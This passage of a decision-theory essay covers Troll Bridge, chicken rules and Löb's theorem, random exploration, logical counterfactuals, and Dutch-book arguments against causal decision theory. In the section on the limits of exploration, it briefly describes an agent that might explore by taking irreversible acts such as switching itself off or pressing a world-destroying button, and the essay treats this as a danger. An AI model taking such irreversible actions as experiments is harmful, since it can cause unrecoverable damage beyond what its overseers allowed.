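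Only a proof triggers the strict rule. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that pictures the number it is about to choose just before each decision, and never at any other time. A brain scan could then provide excellent evidence that the agent was going to take the $5, but not a proof derived from its code. Eve wouldn't trigger the rule either, because she thinks she has a one-in-a-million chance of taking the $100, which isn't zero.

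### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule keeps the agent from knowing in advance what it will do, but it also gives the agent an odd reason for acting. Troll Bridge relies on this kind of reason. The results are Sam Eisenstat's, and Demski's post presents them as a story.

An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll underneath will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic, and will otherwise do nothing. A safe crossing is worth 10 and an explosion −10. The agent can instead wade through the stream, which is worth 0.

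In the logical version, the agent reasons in Peano arithmetic, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, meaning that it proves a contradiction. An inconsistent system proves everything, including that the bridge is safe, so an agent that relied on one would be crossing for a dumb reason. Mathematicians have no real doubt that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so the bridge is safe. The agent wades unless it can prove that crossing has the higher payoff.

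Let S be the statement "If the agent crosses, it gets −10."

1. Suppose there is a proof of S.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. It crosses only when it has a proof that crossing gives 10, so it must have found one.
3. Crossing can't give both −10 and 10. The two proofs together therefore amount to a proof that the agent doesn't cross.
4. But Peano arithmetic can also verify that the agent found its proof, and that finding it makes the agent cross. It therefore proves both that the agent crosses and that it doesn't.
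5. Peano arithmetic is then inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.
6. So if there is a proof of S, crossing really does lead to −10. A proof of S would make S true.
7. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof of S.

The agent finds this proof, sees that wading gives 0, and wades. (Demski's post makes the suppositions in steps 1 and 2 in the opposite order. A reader pointed out that one can't in general apply Löb's theorem inside a further supposition, and the order given here avoids that problem.)

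The agent isn't wrong to wade, but its certainty that the bridge would explode bothers Demski. The bridge is safe only if Peano arithmetic is consistent, and Gödel proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. An agent that insists on proof would therefore never cross. But one would expect it to be unsure what would happen if it did, and instead it reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

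Gurkenglas thought the reasoning sounds sane when rephrased. If I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea. Then I must have proved that I am consistent, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do. So the bridge will blow up, and I had better not cross. Demski accepted this as a fair paraphrase and agreed that the reasoning isn't obviously pathological. The agent never takes a risk without a proof, and it can't have a proof here, so it has some independent reason to think only a broken version of itself would cross. In that respect it is like the weak player who distrusts her own sacrifices.

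### The agent that could afford the risk

That defence isn't available for an agent that does take risks, which is why Demski puts more weight on a probabilistic version. The agent gives probability 1 to whatever it can prove and 0 to whatever it can refute. It then follows three rules:

- If its probability of crossing is 0, it crosses. This is the chicken rule.
- If its probability of not crossing is 0, it doesn't cross.
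- Otherwise, it takes the act with the higher expected utility, and wades if they are equal.

The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Suppose there is a proof that crossing gives −10. The agent is then certain of this, so crossing can't have the higher expected utility. If it crosses anyway, it must do so because of the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge. Once again a proof would make the statement true, so by Löb's theorem there is a proof, and the agent wades.

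The size of the loss makes no difference to this argument. If the explosion reduced the agent's payoff by only 0.000001 and a safe crossing were still worth 10, the agent would still wade, because it is certain that the explosion would happen if it crossed. An agent that merely doubted its own logic would cross as long as it put the chance of a safe crossing above about one in ten million. Even Eve takes the $100 if the hospital bill is small enough.

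The agent's refusal doesn't depend on its starting beliefs either. Evidentialists could blame Eve's trouble on her peculiar opinion of herself, but the agent at the bridge has no such opinion. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski remarks that it would be perfectly reasonable to refuse because one thought one's logic was probably inconsistent, but this agent refuses whatever probability it began with. He now considers the puzzle the real version of the smoking lesion. The agent evaluates an act as EDT does, by adding it to what it knows and seeing what follows, and it avoids a harmless act because the act would be a sign of an internal fault.

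One reader suggested that an agent with a sensible attitude to its own fallibility would cross, because if it is 99% confident in its logic, crossing has a high expected value and it needs no proof. Demski answers that the proof also applies to an uncertain agent, which becomes certain of the conclusion once it finds the proof, so its earlier 99% confidence no longer matters. He describes a version that uses logical induction, a method for giving probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. In that version, the agent may cross safely many times, collecting 10 each time, and then stop crossing when it discovers the proof.

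A limited reasoner that never found the proof would be safe. But the proof is short, and Demski points to work on a form of Löb's theorem for limited proof searches, so he doesn't expect ordinary limits on computation to provide much protection.

### Is the troll fair?

Another objection is that the argument depends on the details of the agent's program. If the logical agent crossed by default instead of wading, the proof would fail. Demski responds by changing the troll so that it also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses by default. This saves the proof but makes the puzzle look rigged, since it seems possible to invent a troll to defeat any given agent.

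One commenter proposed that the troll count a reason as bad whenever the agent crosses despite a proof that crossing is harmful. No agent could then cross safely unless it had ridiculous beliefs about wading. Demski replied that this begs the question, because the troll punishes everyone who doesn't treat proofs about an act as settling its consequences. A troll should punish only what defenders of a decision theory would regard as a mistake.

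That standard seems reasonable, though people can disagree about whether the original troll meets it. According to Demski, some defenders of the proof-based agent see nothing wrong with its thinking that it controls whether arithmetic is consistent, so they consider the problem unfair. The probabilistic version is harder to dismiss as unfair, because hardly anyone would say that having given crossing a probability of zero is a good reason to cross. If the agent crossed because it thought the odds were good, the troll would leave it alone.

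### Right for an observer

The logical agent crosses only if it has proved that the bridge is safe, and it can prove that only if its logic is inconsistent. So someone who has read its code and sees it step onto the bridge should run. A commenter on Troll Bridge therefore argued that the agent's belief about crossing is correct for an observer but not the right one for the agent to use in deciding, because the consistency of its logic controls what it does, not the other way around. Demski agreed.

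At the fork in the path, the observer and the agent might differ because they have different evidence: the agent may know its own reasons, while the observer sees only the turn. That explanation doesn't work at the bridge, where both have the same code and can follow the same proof. If the observer is right to expect an explosion and the agent is wrong to act on that expectation, they must differ in how they may use the conclusion.

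Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents an earlier, simpler version of the puzzle and suggests what goes wrong. The agent can choose a safe act worth 5, or a risky act worth 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. It takes the risky act only if it can prove that the act is worth 10. Peano arithmetic proves that if the agent takes the risky act, it gets 0.

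Garrabrant conjectured that we can tell what would follow from an act by what logic proves from it, and how easily. On that account the agent would get 0. Eisenstat thinks it would get 10, or at least that nobody should be certain of the 0. The proof starts from the risky act and infers that the agent's search for a proof must have succeeded. But the search causes the act, so Eisenstat calls this step "causally backwards". The step is logically valid, just as it is valid to infer fire from smoke, but it isn't how we work out what an act would lead to. In a causal model, an intervention would cut the link between the search and the act. Eisenstat says we don't yet have a good equivalent of this for logic.

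Gurkenglas proposed marking which steps in an agent's workings cause which others, and having the agent accept only those proofs about payoffs that never run from effect to cause. But Gurkenglas worried that a ban on backward reasoning would rule out too much. Suppose the bridge is safe exactly when there is a proof that it is safe. It then seems fine to reason, "If I cross, I must have proved that it's safe, so it will be safe." Another commenter replied that in that case the agent could prove the bridge safe without mentioning its own actions.

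Gurkenglas then proposed a bridge that is safe exactly when the agent would decide to cross it. The commenter replied that this isn't enough to justify crossing. Suppose I know that a bridge is rotten and that I won't cross it. Then "the bridge is safe if and only if I cross" is true, because both halves are false, but I should still stay off. The agent also needs to know why the statement is true. The agent can rely on it if the troll inspects the agent's decision and repairs the bridge accordingly, but not if the statement is true only because the agent won't cross.

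A third party can judge the agent's choice without predicting the agent or sharing its predicament. *Third-person counterfactuals* distinguishes considering X while deciding whether to do it from considering X while judging whether another agent should have done it. The judge can ask whether a different agent would have done better in the same place. In the logical version of Troll Bridge, a program whose only instruction is "cross" would get 10, so the judge can call the cautious agent's choice a poor one. The observer is still right to run if the cautious agent ever steps onto the bridge.

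Demski and Garrabrant think correct answers seem so easy from outside because we describe a problem as a world with a hole where the agent goes, and then try different agents in the hole. That description already gives us most of the answer. The agent in the hole can't do the same, because it sees a world that contains it and in which it will do one particular thing.

### Trying the act to see what happens

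If Eve doesn't know what happens when a healthy woman takes the $100, she could simply take it now and then. Demski places this idea at the end of a series of rules, each of which makes an agent more willing to do what it expects not to do:

- Do an act if you have proved that you won't do it.
- Do an act if you think it has probability zero.
- Do an act if you think its probability is below some small threshold.
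- Do each act at random with some small probability, whatever you expect.

The last of these is exploration. Like a tremble in game theory, it keeps every act possible, but the agent explores deliberately and without being damaged.

Random exploration would cure Eve of refusing the $100. Suppose she lets a random device make her take it on one occasion in 1,000. Rays would then account for only about one in 1,000 of the times she takes it. Taking it would be worth about $99 to her, so she would begin taking it every time. She would start even before the device first selected it, because knowing that she explores is enough to change her calculation.

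A vague doubt about what she will do wouldn't have the same effect. Gurkenglas suggested giving every act a vanishingly small probability to avoid dividing by zero. Garrabrant replied that this was a form of exploration, and that mere uncertainty would be worse because nothing would justify it. Demski and Garrabrant also dislike relying on a stray cosmic ray, because a hardware failure isn't usually what you want to imagine when you consider doing something else.

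Garrabrant added that an agent can in effect follow CDT if it has a truly random source that influences nothing else in the world. The random source replaces the usual causes of the act, including the ray, just as an intervention does in a model. Medical researchers assign treatments at random for the same reason. If patients chose for themselves, the sickest might all choose the new drug and make it look deadly.

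### What exploration can't show

Exploration shows what happens when an agent does something unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it does the same thing as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that explores applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is a superb judge of character, or can read the applicant's source code, and wants someone who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it. A theft during random exploration might go well, because the interviewer can't foresee it or doesn't think a single anomaly is worth punishing. An agent that learned from this to steal as a policy wouldn't get the job.

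Garrabrant gives a purer case, another game of matching pennies. This time you win if your opponent picks the same side as you. He can't foresee your pick, but he knows the probability that you pick heads. He picks heads if that probability is below one half, and tails otherwise. If you nearly always pick tails and explore heads 1% of the time, he picks heads, so you lose whenever you pick tails and win whenever you explore. In your records, heads always wins. But if you switch to picking heads 99% of the time, he switches to tails, and you still lose 99% of the time. Picking each side half the time would win half the time, but you wouldn't learn that from the records of either strategy.

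This isn't a problem for Eve's choice. The rays' effect doesn't depend on what she is thinking, so the $100 is worth the same whether she takes it on a whim or as a policy. The worry applies when somebody else is watching and responds to the kind of agent she is, as a doctor at the fork might.

Exploration can also be dangerous. Garrabrant points out that an agent without a reset button will sometimes explore by doing things it can't undo, such as switching itself off. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying a given option at random each time it chooses, it has about a 63% chance of having tried that option by its thousandth choice. That chance is far too high if the option is a button that destroys the world, as Demski supposes in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*.

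The agent also mustn't be able to tell when it is about to explore. If it could, it might treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing from it about its ordinary choices. Eve, for example, might conclude that the $100 is safe when the device picks it and fatal otherwise.

Without exploration, though, an agent has hardly any evidence about the acts it rarely takes. Demski treats very improbable acts like impossible ones because the agent's expectations for them are therefore likely to be bad. A few deliberate trials wouldn't tell Eve much either. Even if she took the $100 ten times and came to no harm, the usual statistical test at the 95% level couldn't rule out a 25% chance of harm each time.

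Exploration does not get an agent across Troll Bridge, because the troll can treat it as another dumb reason for crossing. Suppose an agent that sometimes explores has a proof that crossing gives −10. It will then cross only if it is exploring or if the chicken rule applies, and the troll blows up the bridge in both cases. So if there is a proof that crossing gives −10, crossing does give −10, and by Löb's theorem such a proof again exists.

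A simple learner that works by trial and error proves nothing, and whether it keeps crossing depends on its initial expectations. If it starts out optimistic, it crosses safely and keeps crossing. If it starts out pessimistic, it crosses only when exploring and gets blown up each time, so it never learns that an ordinary crossing is safe. Demski doesn't consider this a true Troll Bridge, because there is nothing wrong with the learner's reasoning, given that every crossing it tried ended in an explosion. The logical agent, by contrast, may stop crossing even after a long run of safe crossings.

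Demski calls the result a catch-22. Agents need something like the chicken rule to protect them from spurious proofs, but the rule allows another bad proof of the same general kind.

### Can the agent avoid the proof?

One commenter suggested that the agent could cross by thinking less. It would reason that it is generally reasonable, so it will probably be fine if it crosses, and stop there. If the agent has already found the proof, it could return to its earlier beliefs and mark that line of thought as forbidden.

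Demski objected that the agent needs some way of knowing when to stop. Because the proof is short, the agent would have to stop very early, when its thinking tends to be worst. If it stops because it has seen the proof, it has stopped too late. Going back is also difficult, because the agent has to act as though it were ignorant of the proof while avoiding thoughts that would remind it. These objections don't show that no agent could manage this, but they do show that "stop thinking" isn't yet a decision theory, because it doesn't specify when to stop.

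Jessica Taylor's *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* (2020) questions the supposition itself. In its example, you learn that you are a robot with a certain source code. You believe you can do X or Y, and you do X. Later you simulate the code and find that it does X. On one of Taylor's proposals, if you had done Y, you would have had different source code. An agent that imagined crossing would then imagine being a program that crosses, and needn't conclude that its actual program had broken down. Fernandes's rule similarly implies that if a woman who learned her habit as a child had gone right, she would have been someone who goes right. Taylor's other proposal is to do without such counterfactuals.

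Demski's own proposal, from 2021, is that agents should learn what their acts would lead to instead of deducing it. He distinguishes the conditional expectation, which must respect every proof, from a counterfactual expectation, which must agree with what happens whenever the agent actually does the act but may otherwise differ from what the agent can prove.

Suppose the conditional and counterfactual expectations both start at 10 for crossing and 0 for wading. The Troll Bridge argument begins by supposing there is a proof that crossing gives −10. Under that supposition, the conditional expectation for crossing falls to −10, but the counterfactual expectation can stay at 10. If the agent decides by the counterfactual expectation, it still crosses, and it does so because crossing looks like a good idea. The troll then has no reason to blow up the bridge, so the agent gets 10. Since a proof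 that crossing gives −10 would no longer lead to that outcome, Löb's theorem doesn't apply. This argument therefore doesn't produce the proof, and both expectations for crossing can remain at 10.

A commenter was uneasy about an agent that would stick to a belief after its own logic had refuted it, and wondered what else such an agent might ignore. Demski answered that an agent that reasons this way has no actual refutation to ignore, because its expectations conflict only within the supposition that it breaks its habit. This is ingenious, but it requires trusting the agent's learned expectation over its logic in the cases where the agent can't check which is right.

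Demski hadn't worked out a full theory, but one of his suggestions uses conditional bets, which return the stake if the condition isn't met. A bet that the bridge will hold if the agent crosses would pay out after a safe crossing, lose after an explosion, and be void if the agent waded. The usual way of building such a bet out of ordinary ones makes it worthless as soon as somebody proves that crossing leads to an explosion. Demski would treat the conditional bet as basic, so that its price depends on what happens when the agent does cross. Hájek had wanted conditional probabilities to be basic so that they would exist for acts of probability zero. Demski's conditional probabilities could also differ from the usual ratio where that ratio is well defined.

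An easier solution would be to follow CDT and allow the two expectations to differ in practice as well. Demski rejects this because he thinks an agent whose expectations differ can be made to accept a sure loss.

He would also have the agent try an act only when the information seems worth the risk, instead of exploring at random. Suppose Eve thinks there is a 10% chance that taking the $100 on purpose is harmless, and a 90% chance that it leads to the hospital as it always has. Suppose also that one attempt would show her which is true. If her fears are right, the attempt leaves her $901 worse off than taking the $1. If they are wrong, she gains $99 then and on every later occasion. The attempt is worth making if she expects to face the choice at least 82 times, because 10% of 82 × $99 is slightly more than 90% of $901. If she expects to face it only once, she will take the $1 and won't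 learn whether taking the $100 on purpose is harmless.

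## Whether the disagreement can be turned into a sure loss

Suppose you buy a bet from a bookmaker for $2 because you think it is a bargain, and a minute later you sell it back for $1 because you now think it is worthless. You have lost a dollar, whatever the bet was about. Philosophers use the term "Dutch book" for a set of bets that the agent finds acceptable one at a time but that together guarantee a loss. Many use it as a test of coherence. If someone can do this to you without knowing anything you don't, something is wrong with your beliefs or with the way you choose.

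Demski thinks an agent fails this test whenever its counterfactual and conditional expectations differ for an act it might take. Appel's agent at the fork looks easy to exploit, because it values going right at about −10 when it imagines the act and about −1,010 when it conditions on going right.

### Bets too small to tempt the agent

Demski first made the argument in 2019, in *Dutch-Booking CDT*, using a case called Death in Damascus. Death has an appointment tomorrow with an agent who follows CDT, in either Damascus or Aleppo, and Death's appointment book is never wrong. The agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. If he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, he gives himself a 50% chance of surviving whichever he picks. As part of his choice, he can pay 1 unit of utility for a bet that returns 3 if he survives. He values the bet at 1.5, so he buys it. Once he has chosen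 a city, he realises that Death will be there too and that the bet is worthless. The bookmaker then gives him half a unit in return for a promise to pay 3 if he survives. The two payments of 3 cancel out, so he has lost half a unit whether or not he survives.

He may foresee all this and still buy the first bet. The bookmaker will make the second offer either way, so refusing the first wouldn't stop him from accepting the second.

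Appel tried the same trick at the fork. To exploit the agent's change of opinion about right turns, the bookmaker has to get it to turn right, so Appel imagined a bet that costs 1 and pays 12 if the agent goes right and no ray hits it. Going right with this bet is worth about −10 − 1 + 12, or 1, which is better than the 0 it gets for going left. A healthy agent would therefore go right, and a right turn would no longer be a sign of a ray. The agent would sell the bet for half a unit only if it thought its chance of having escaped a ray was less than about 4%, but it would be almost certain that it had escaped. Appel concluded that the trick works in Death in Damascus but not in every case where the two expectations differ.

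Demski replied with much smaller bets and moved the first one to before the choice. He supposed that a ray strikes one time in a million, and that the agent also deliberately goes right to explore one time in a billion.

1. Before choosing, the agent can pay 1 millionth of a unit for a bet that returns 2 if it goes right and a ray hits it. This has about a one-in-a-million chance of happening, so the bet is worth about 2 millionths and the agent buys it.
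2. While choosing, the agent can receive a tenth of a millionth by promising to pay 2 if it goes right and a ray hits it. It means to go left, and when it imagines going left, it sees no chance of having to pay. It accepts.

The two payments of 2 cancel out, which leaves the agent 0.9 millionths poorer. These bets are far too small to make the right-hand path worth taking.

But the loss is certain only if the agent accepts the second offer on both paths, and it would have no reason to accept if it went right. An agent that imagined going right would give the ray a one-in-a-million chance, so the promise would cost it 2 millionths on average and bring in only a tenth of a millionth.

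### The revised argument

Demski's October 2020 revision closes this gap with a bet that seems worthless to the agent when it chooses, whichever act it imagines taking.

Call the act *a*. Let *c* be the agent's counterfactual expectation for it, E(U | do(*a*)), and let *e* be its conditional expectation, E(U | *a*). Suppose that *c* is higher than *e*, as it is for the right turn. (If *e* is higher, the bookmaker reverses the bet.)

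1. Before the choice, the bookmaker offers a bet at a price of 2*d*. If the agent does *a*, the bet pays *c* − U, where U is the utility the agent gets from the original problem. If this is negative, the agent pays the bookmaker. If the agent does anything else, nobody pays.
2. The agent does *a* with probability P(*a*), and in that case it expects U to be *e*. The bet is therefore worth P(*a*) × (*c* − *e*). The bookmaker sets 2*d* below this, so the agent buys.
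3. While the agent is choosing, the bookmaker offers to buy the bet back for *d*. Each act now comes in two forms, one in which the agent keeps the bet and one in which it sells.
4. When the agent imagines doing *a*, it expects U to be *c*, so it expects the bet to pay *c* − *c*, which is nothing. It would rather have *d*.
5. When it imagines any other act, the bet pays nothing. It would again rather have *d*.
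6. So the agent sells whatever it does, and it has lost *d*.

At the fork, *c* is −10.001. If a ray sends the agent right, U is −1,010 and the bet pays 999.999. If the agent goes right in good health, U is −10 and the agent owes 0.001. Nearly all right turns involve a ray, and such a turn happens about once in a million choices, so the bet is worth about 0.001 beforehand. Suppose the bookmaker charges 0.0008 for it.

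| When the agent values the bet | Value of the bet | Bookmaker's offer | Agent's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before choosing | about 0.001 | sells it for 0.0008 | buys |
| While imagining the right-hand path | 0 | buys it for 0.0004 | sells |
| While imagining the left-hand path | 0 | buys it for 0.0004 | sells |

The bet's value is zero on the right-hand path because a one-in-a-million chance of winning 999.999 exactly balances the near certainty of owing 0.001. This also answers Appel's objection, because the bet doesn't make the right-hand path any more attractive.

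The agent changes its opinion of the bet although nothing has happened in between. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, explains that such changes arise because a follower of CDT values her own future act as she would any other uncertain event, using conditional probabilities, and uses the causal calculation only for the options in front of her now. Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, blames guaranteed losses of this kind on the idea that agents have a special perspective on the acts they are considering, which lets them ignore evidence that observers can see.

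### Is the bookmaker cheating?

Anyone with inside information can win money from people who lack it, so a Dutch book is a fair test only if the bookmaker knows no more than the agent. Demski's bookmaker meets this condition because he uses *c*, *e* and P(*a*), all of which the agent knows, and doesn't need to predict what the agent will do.

The agent could say that by the time it sells, it has learned which path it is taking. Demski answers that imagining an act isn't the same as learning that one will do it. Even if the agent had learned something, it should never buy a bet that it knows it will want to sell at a loss whatever it learns.

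A sensible agent might therefore refuse the bet, since it can foresee paying 0.0008 and getting back 0.0004. The bookmaker can get around this, as in Death in Damascus, by offering 0.0004 to anyone who will take the other side of the bet, whether or not they have bought it. The agent knows it will accept that offer either way, so buying the bet still seems to be worth 0.0002.

Demski also assumes that the bets change nothing else. One reader objected that buying the bet might alter what the agent later does, which would change the probabilities that made the bet worth buying. Demski suggested shrinking the stakes, for instance to a thousandth of their size, because a small enough bet won't affect a choice unless two options are almost exactly tied. Going left at the fork is better by 10, so this assumption seems safe.

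People who think deliberation crowds out prediction may object to any bet on one's own acts. But only buying the bet depends on how likely the agent is to go right, and the agent buys it before deliberating, when even Levi allows self-prediction. To sell the bet, the agent only has to imagine each path.

The argument needs P(*a*) to be above zero. If the agent is certain that it won't go right, the bet is worth nothing beforehand and the bookmaker can't sell it. A defender of CDT could say that this is normal, because an agent that knows how it calculates can work out what it will do. Its two expectations would then agree for the act it takes, and it would have no conditional expectation for any other act. Demski replies that real agents seldom know their own choices with certainty, and that CDT is meant to advise everyone, including agents who don't always follow it.

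### Seizure insurance

Even if the probability is above zero, the argument may depend on where that probability comes from. Alex Mennen, a commenter on the revised argument, considered an agent that has a favourite option but must leave a small chance of each of the others. At the fork, its favourite is to go left and sell the bet. When it does so, it loses nothing by selling, because the bet is worthless on the left-hand path. The bet was valuable only because the agent occasionally goes right, and on those rare occasions it may not have sold, so the loss isn't certain.

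Perhaps the agent can also decide in advance whether to sell on those rare occasions. Mennen thought that it would then keep the bet. The expectation *c* describes what would follow if the agent chose to go right, but on those occasions it would go right only because its attempt to go left had failed.

Demski granted that an exploring agent needn't lose anything, but said CDT still recommends the losing trades. This charge is weaker than the original because it criticizes CDT's advice about acts the agent doesn't choose.

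Charlie Steiner, another commenter, imagined a button that you don't want to press but might press during a seizure. Before choosing, you buy "seizure insurance", which pays out if you press the button. You decide not to press it, conclude that you don't need the insurance, and sell it. Occasionally, you have a seizure and press the button anyway. Steiner doubted that an agent would sell the insurance if it distinguished its choice from what its body then does, and suggested that CDT could treat the decision as the act and the seizure as part of the environment.

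The figures for the fork support Steiner. Suppose the ray strikes after the agent has decided to go left. The agent still has a one-in-a-million chance of ending up on the right-hand path and collecting 999.999, so the bet is still worth about 0.001 and the agent should refuse 0.0004 for it. Over a million choices with one ray, the totals are:

| | Paid for the bets | Received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
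| Agent that keeps the bet | 800 | about 1,000 | about +200 |
| Agent that sells the bet | 800 | 400 | −400 |

The agent that sells is like a driver who cancels her accident insurance because she has decided not to crash.

Treating decisions as the options also removes the disagreement that the bookmaker was exploiting, as it did for Eve. If the agent has some chance of deciding to go right, the counterfactual and conditional expectations for that decision are both −10.001. This gives Demski the agreement he wants without requiring the agent to believe that a ray would have hit it.

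This solution doesn't work if the ray changes the decision itself. An agent that has decided to go left then has nothing to insure against, so it may as well take the 0.0004. Whether there is a sure loss depends entirely on what the one agent in a million that a ray has caused to decide to go right does with its bet. If it calculates as CDT requires, using the beliefs it had beforehand, it assigns a one-in-a-million probability to a ray having struck and sells a bet that is about to pay 999.999 for 0.0004. If it keeps the bet instead, agents of this kind gain about 0.0006 per choice on average.

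An agent that finds itself deciding to go right after a lifetime of going left has good reason to keep that bet. A defender of CDT can agree by holding that an agent should calculate its expectations from the beliefs it has while deciding. By then it should suspect a ray, so its two expectations for going right are equal and the bookmaker can't exploit it.

### How much a rare deviation can cost

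The bookmaker cannot take more than the agent thinks the bet is worth, which is P(*a*) × (*c* − *e*). At the fork, the difference between the two expectations stays close to 1,000, so the possible loss shrinks roughly in proportion to the chance of a ray.

| Chance that a ray sends the agent right | Most the agent can lose per choice | Choices needed to lose 1 unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 | about 1 |
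| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 0.001 | about 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | about 0.000001 | about 1,000,000 |
| 0 | 0 | no number is enough |

Traditionally, any sure loss counts as irrational, however small. Demski uses a weaker standard, taken from logical induction, for agents with limited reasoning ability. It allows them to lose a little to clever bookmakers as long as nobody can exploit them without limit. By that standard, an agent could go on for a long time with two very different expectations for a very rare act.

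The bookmaker could raise the stakes to compensate. But if rays strike one agent in a billion, a bet worth 1 unit beforehand would have to pay about a billion, which is a million times the harm the ray does. An agent would very likely behave differently with a prize that large at stake.

So the argument is weakest against agents with the firmest habits, although an observer learns the most from their deviations. In the dollar version of the problem, Carl, who follows CDT, takes the $1 only if a ray makes him. He values taking it at just under $1 when he imagines the act, and at −$999 when he conditions on it. Even if the bookmaker's scheme worked perfectly, it would cost Carl at most a tenth of a cent per choice, whereas Eve loses $99 per choice because she decides by conditional expectation.

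Demski concludes only that the two expectations should agree. He doesn't think the argument favours EDT, and because of Troll Bridge he still wants agents to decide by the counterfactual expectation.

### Losing money on a common act

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a loss that doesn't depend on a rare act. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted, with 75% accuracy, what the buyer would do, and put $3 in each box she expected him to leave.

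Whichever box the buyer takes has only a 25% chance of containing the $3, so on average it is worth 75 cents and he loses 25 cents. An EDT agent sees this and buys nothing. A follower of CDT reasons that the money is already in place. The seller can't have expected him to take both boxes, so at least one of them contains $3. He must give at least one box at least a 50% chance of containing the money. That makes it worth at least $1.50, so he buys it.

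Oesterheld and Conitzer turn this average loss into a certain one by adding an earlier choice. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday and, as an onlooker would, expects to lose 25 cents on it. He therefore pays the 20 cents, though he could have kept his money by refusing both offers.

The seller doesn't need to predict the buyer very accurately. If she is right 51% of the time, she can put $2.02 in the boxes instead of $3. A follower of CDT will still buy, and she will make about a cent per sale on average.

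Oesterheld and Conitzer call the result a "devastating counterexample" to the orthodox form of CDT. It is harder to dismiss as negligible than Demski's, because the buyer takes a box every time. But it requires someone to have predicted the agent's choice and arranged the boxes accordingly. Nobody makes such a prediction at the fork, and being about to turn right doesn't cause a ray to strike. A person could therefore accept this objection to CDT and still have no reason to count the ray against the right-hand path.

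### Causalist replies

Weatherson points out that CDT is now a family of theories, which agree about Newcomb's problem but can disagree when the best option depends on what a predictor expected. In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz prefers a version on which an option must look best at the moment of choice, not just before deliberation begins. The buyer thinks a box is probably empty once he settles on it, and that both are probably full once he settles on buying nothing, so on this version he should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay on Monday.

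If she can foresee it, no option is stable. Schwarz thinks buying nothing is intuitively better, but he would understand someone who said that rationality gives no guidance here. In this case, at least, he doesn't think CDT endorses choices that add up to a sure loss. So CDT may not recommend the loss, but the buyer still has to do something on Tuesday, and the obvious advice is to walk away. Oesterheld and Conitzer also want a theory for agents that can't hide how they will choose, such as a computer program whose code the seller has read. Tossing a coin doesn't help if the seller sees the buyer toss it and then empties the boxes.

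Schwarz's approach does better in Psycho Insurance, a case of Ahmed's that Schwarz discusses elsewhere. Pressing a button costs you $1 if a reliable predictor expected you to press it, and earns you $1 if she expected you not to. Afterwards you can bet on her accuracy, winning 50 cents if she was right and losing $1.50 if she was wrong. You trust her, so you will take the bet. Pressing the button then costs you 50 cents whatever she predicted. Yet if you think she more likely than not expected you to press, the usual calculation favours pressing, because not pressing would probably mean losing the $1.50. Like Eve, you would make a bad expectation of yourself true by acting on it. Schwarz answers that not pressing is also stable and leaves you 50 cents richer, so you should settle on that.

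Some causalists accept that a rational agent can sometimes lose money predictably. In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow compares this to a tragedy of the commons, in which each herder sensibly grazes one more cow and together they ruin the pasture. An agent that can't bind itself to a plan may likewise ruin itself through a series of rational choices. Schwarz objects that herders who cared only about the total good would never end up in such a tragedy, and that an agent's earlier and later selves do care about the same total. The objection seems right for the bets at the fork, where the agent wants the same thing when it buys as when it sells.

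Solomon discusses a related pair of problems from Jack Spencer and Ian Wells. You can take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes. A reliable predictor has put $100 in one box if she expected you to take the other, or $50 in each if she expected you to take the envelope. CDT never recommends the envelope, because at least one box always seems to be worth $50 or more. In Spencer's sequel, you first choose between a room with $35 in it and a room with the envelope and the boxes. A follower of CDT takes the $35, because she expects that in the other room she would pick a box and find it empty. She therefore passes up the guaranteed $40 in the envelope.

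Solomon replies that a follower of CDT who dislikes risk can take the envelope. In his example, the agent values an option by starting from its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by the square of its probability. With suitable beliefs about the prediction, the agent values each box at only $31.25.

The same formula is less helpful when the two boxes are priced at $1 each. If the buyer thinks a box has a 50% chance of containing $3, buying it is worth −1 + 3 × 0.25, or −25 cents, to him, so he leaves it. But once he expects to buy nothing, he should think that the seller probably expected this and filled both boxes. If her mistakes are evenly divided, each box has an 87.5% chance of containing the money. Buying one is then worth about $1.30 to him after allowing for his dislike of risk, so he wants to buy one.

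A more direct remedy is to have the agent choose a whole plan instead of one act at a time. Rothfus (2022), in *A plan-based causal decision theory*, proposes a version of CDT that removes the mismatch between how an agent values present and future acts in Spencer's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a similar idea, in which the agent follows the plan it would have committed to at the outset. This saves the buyer his 20 cents on Monday, since a plan to refuse both offers is better than a plan to pay, but it doesn't help if the only choice is Tuesday's.

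They also find it hard to say when the outset is. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans its brain on Friday, and the agent faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If the agent makes its plan on Thursday, it should plan to take one box, because the plan could still influence the scan. Without the peppermint decision, its first decision would come after the scan, and it should take both boxes. It is odd for an earlier decision about a peppermint to change how many boxes the agent should take.

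At the fork, it doesn't matter when the agent makes its plan, because no plan influences the rays. Buying the bet for 0.0008 and selling it for 0.0004 is worse than not buying it.
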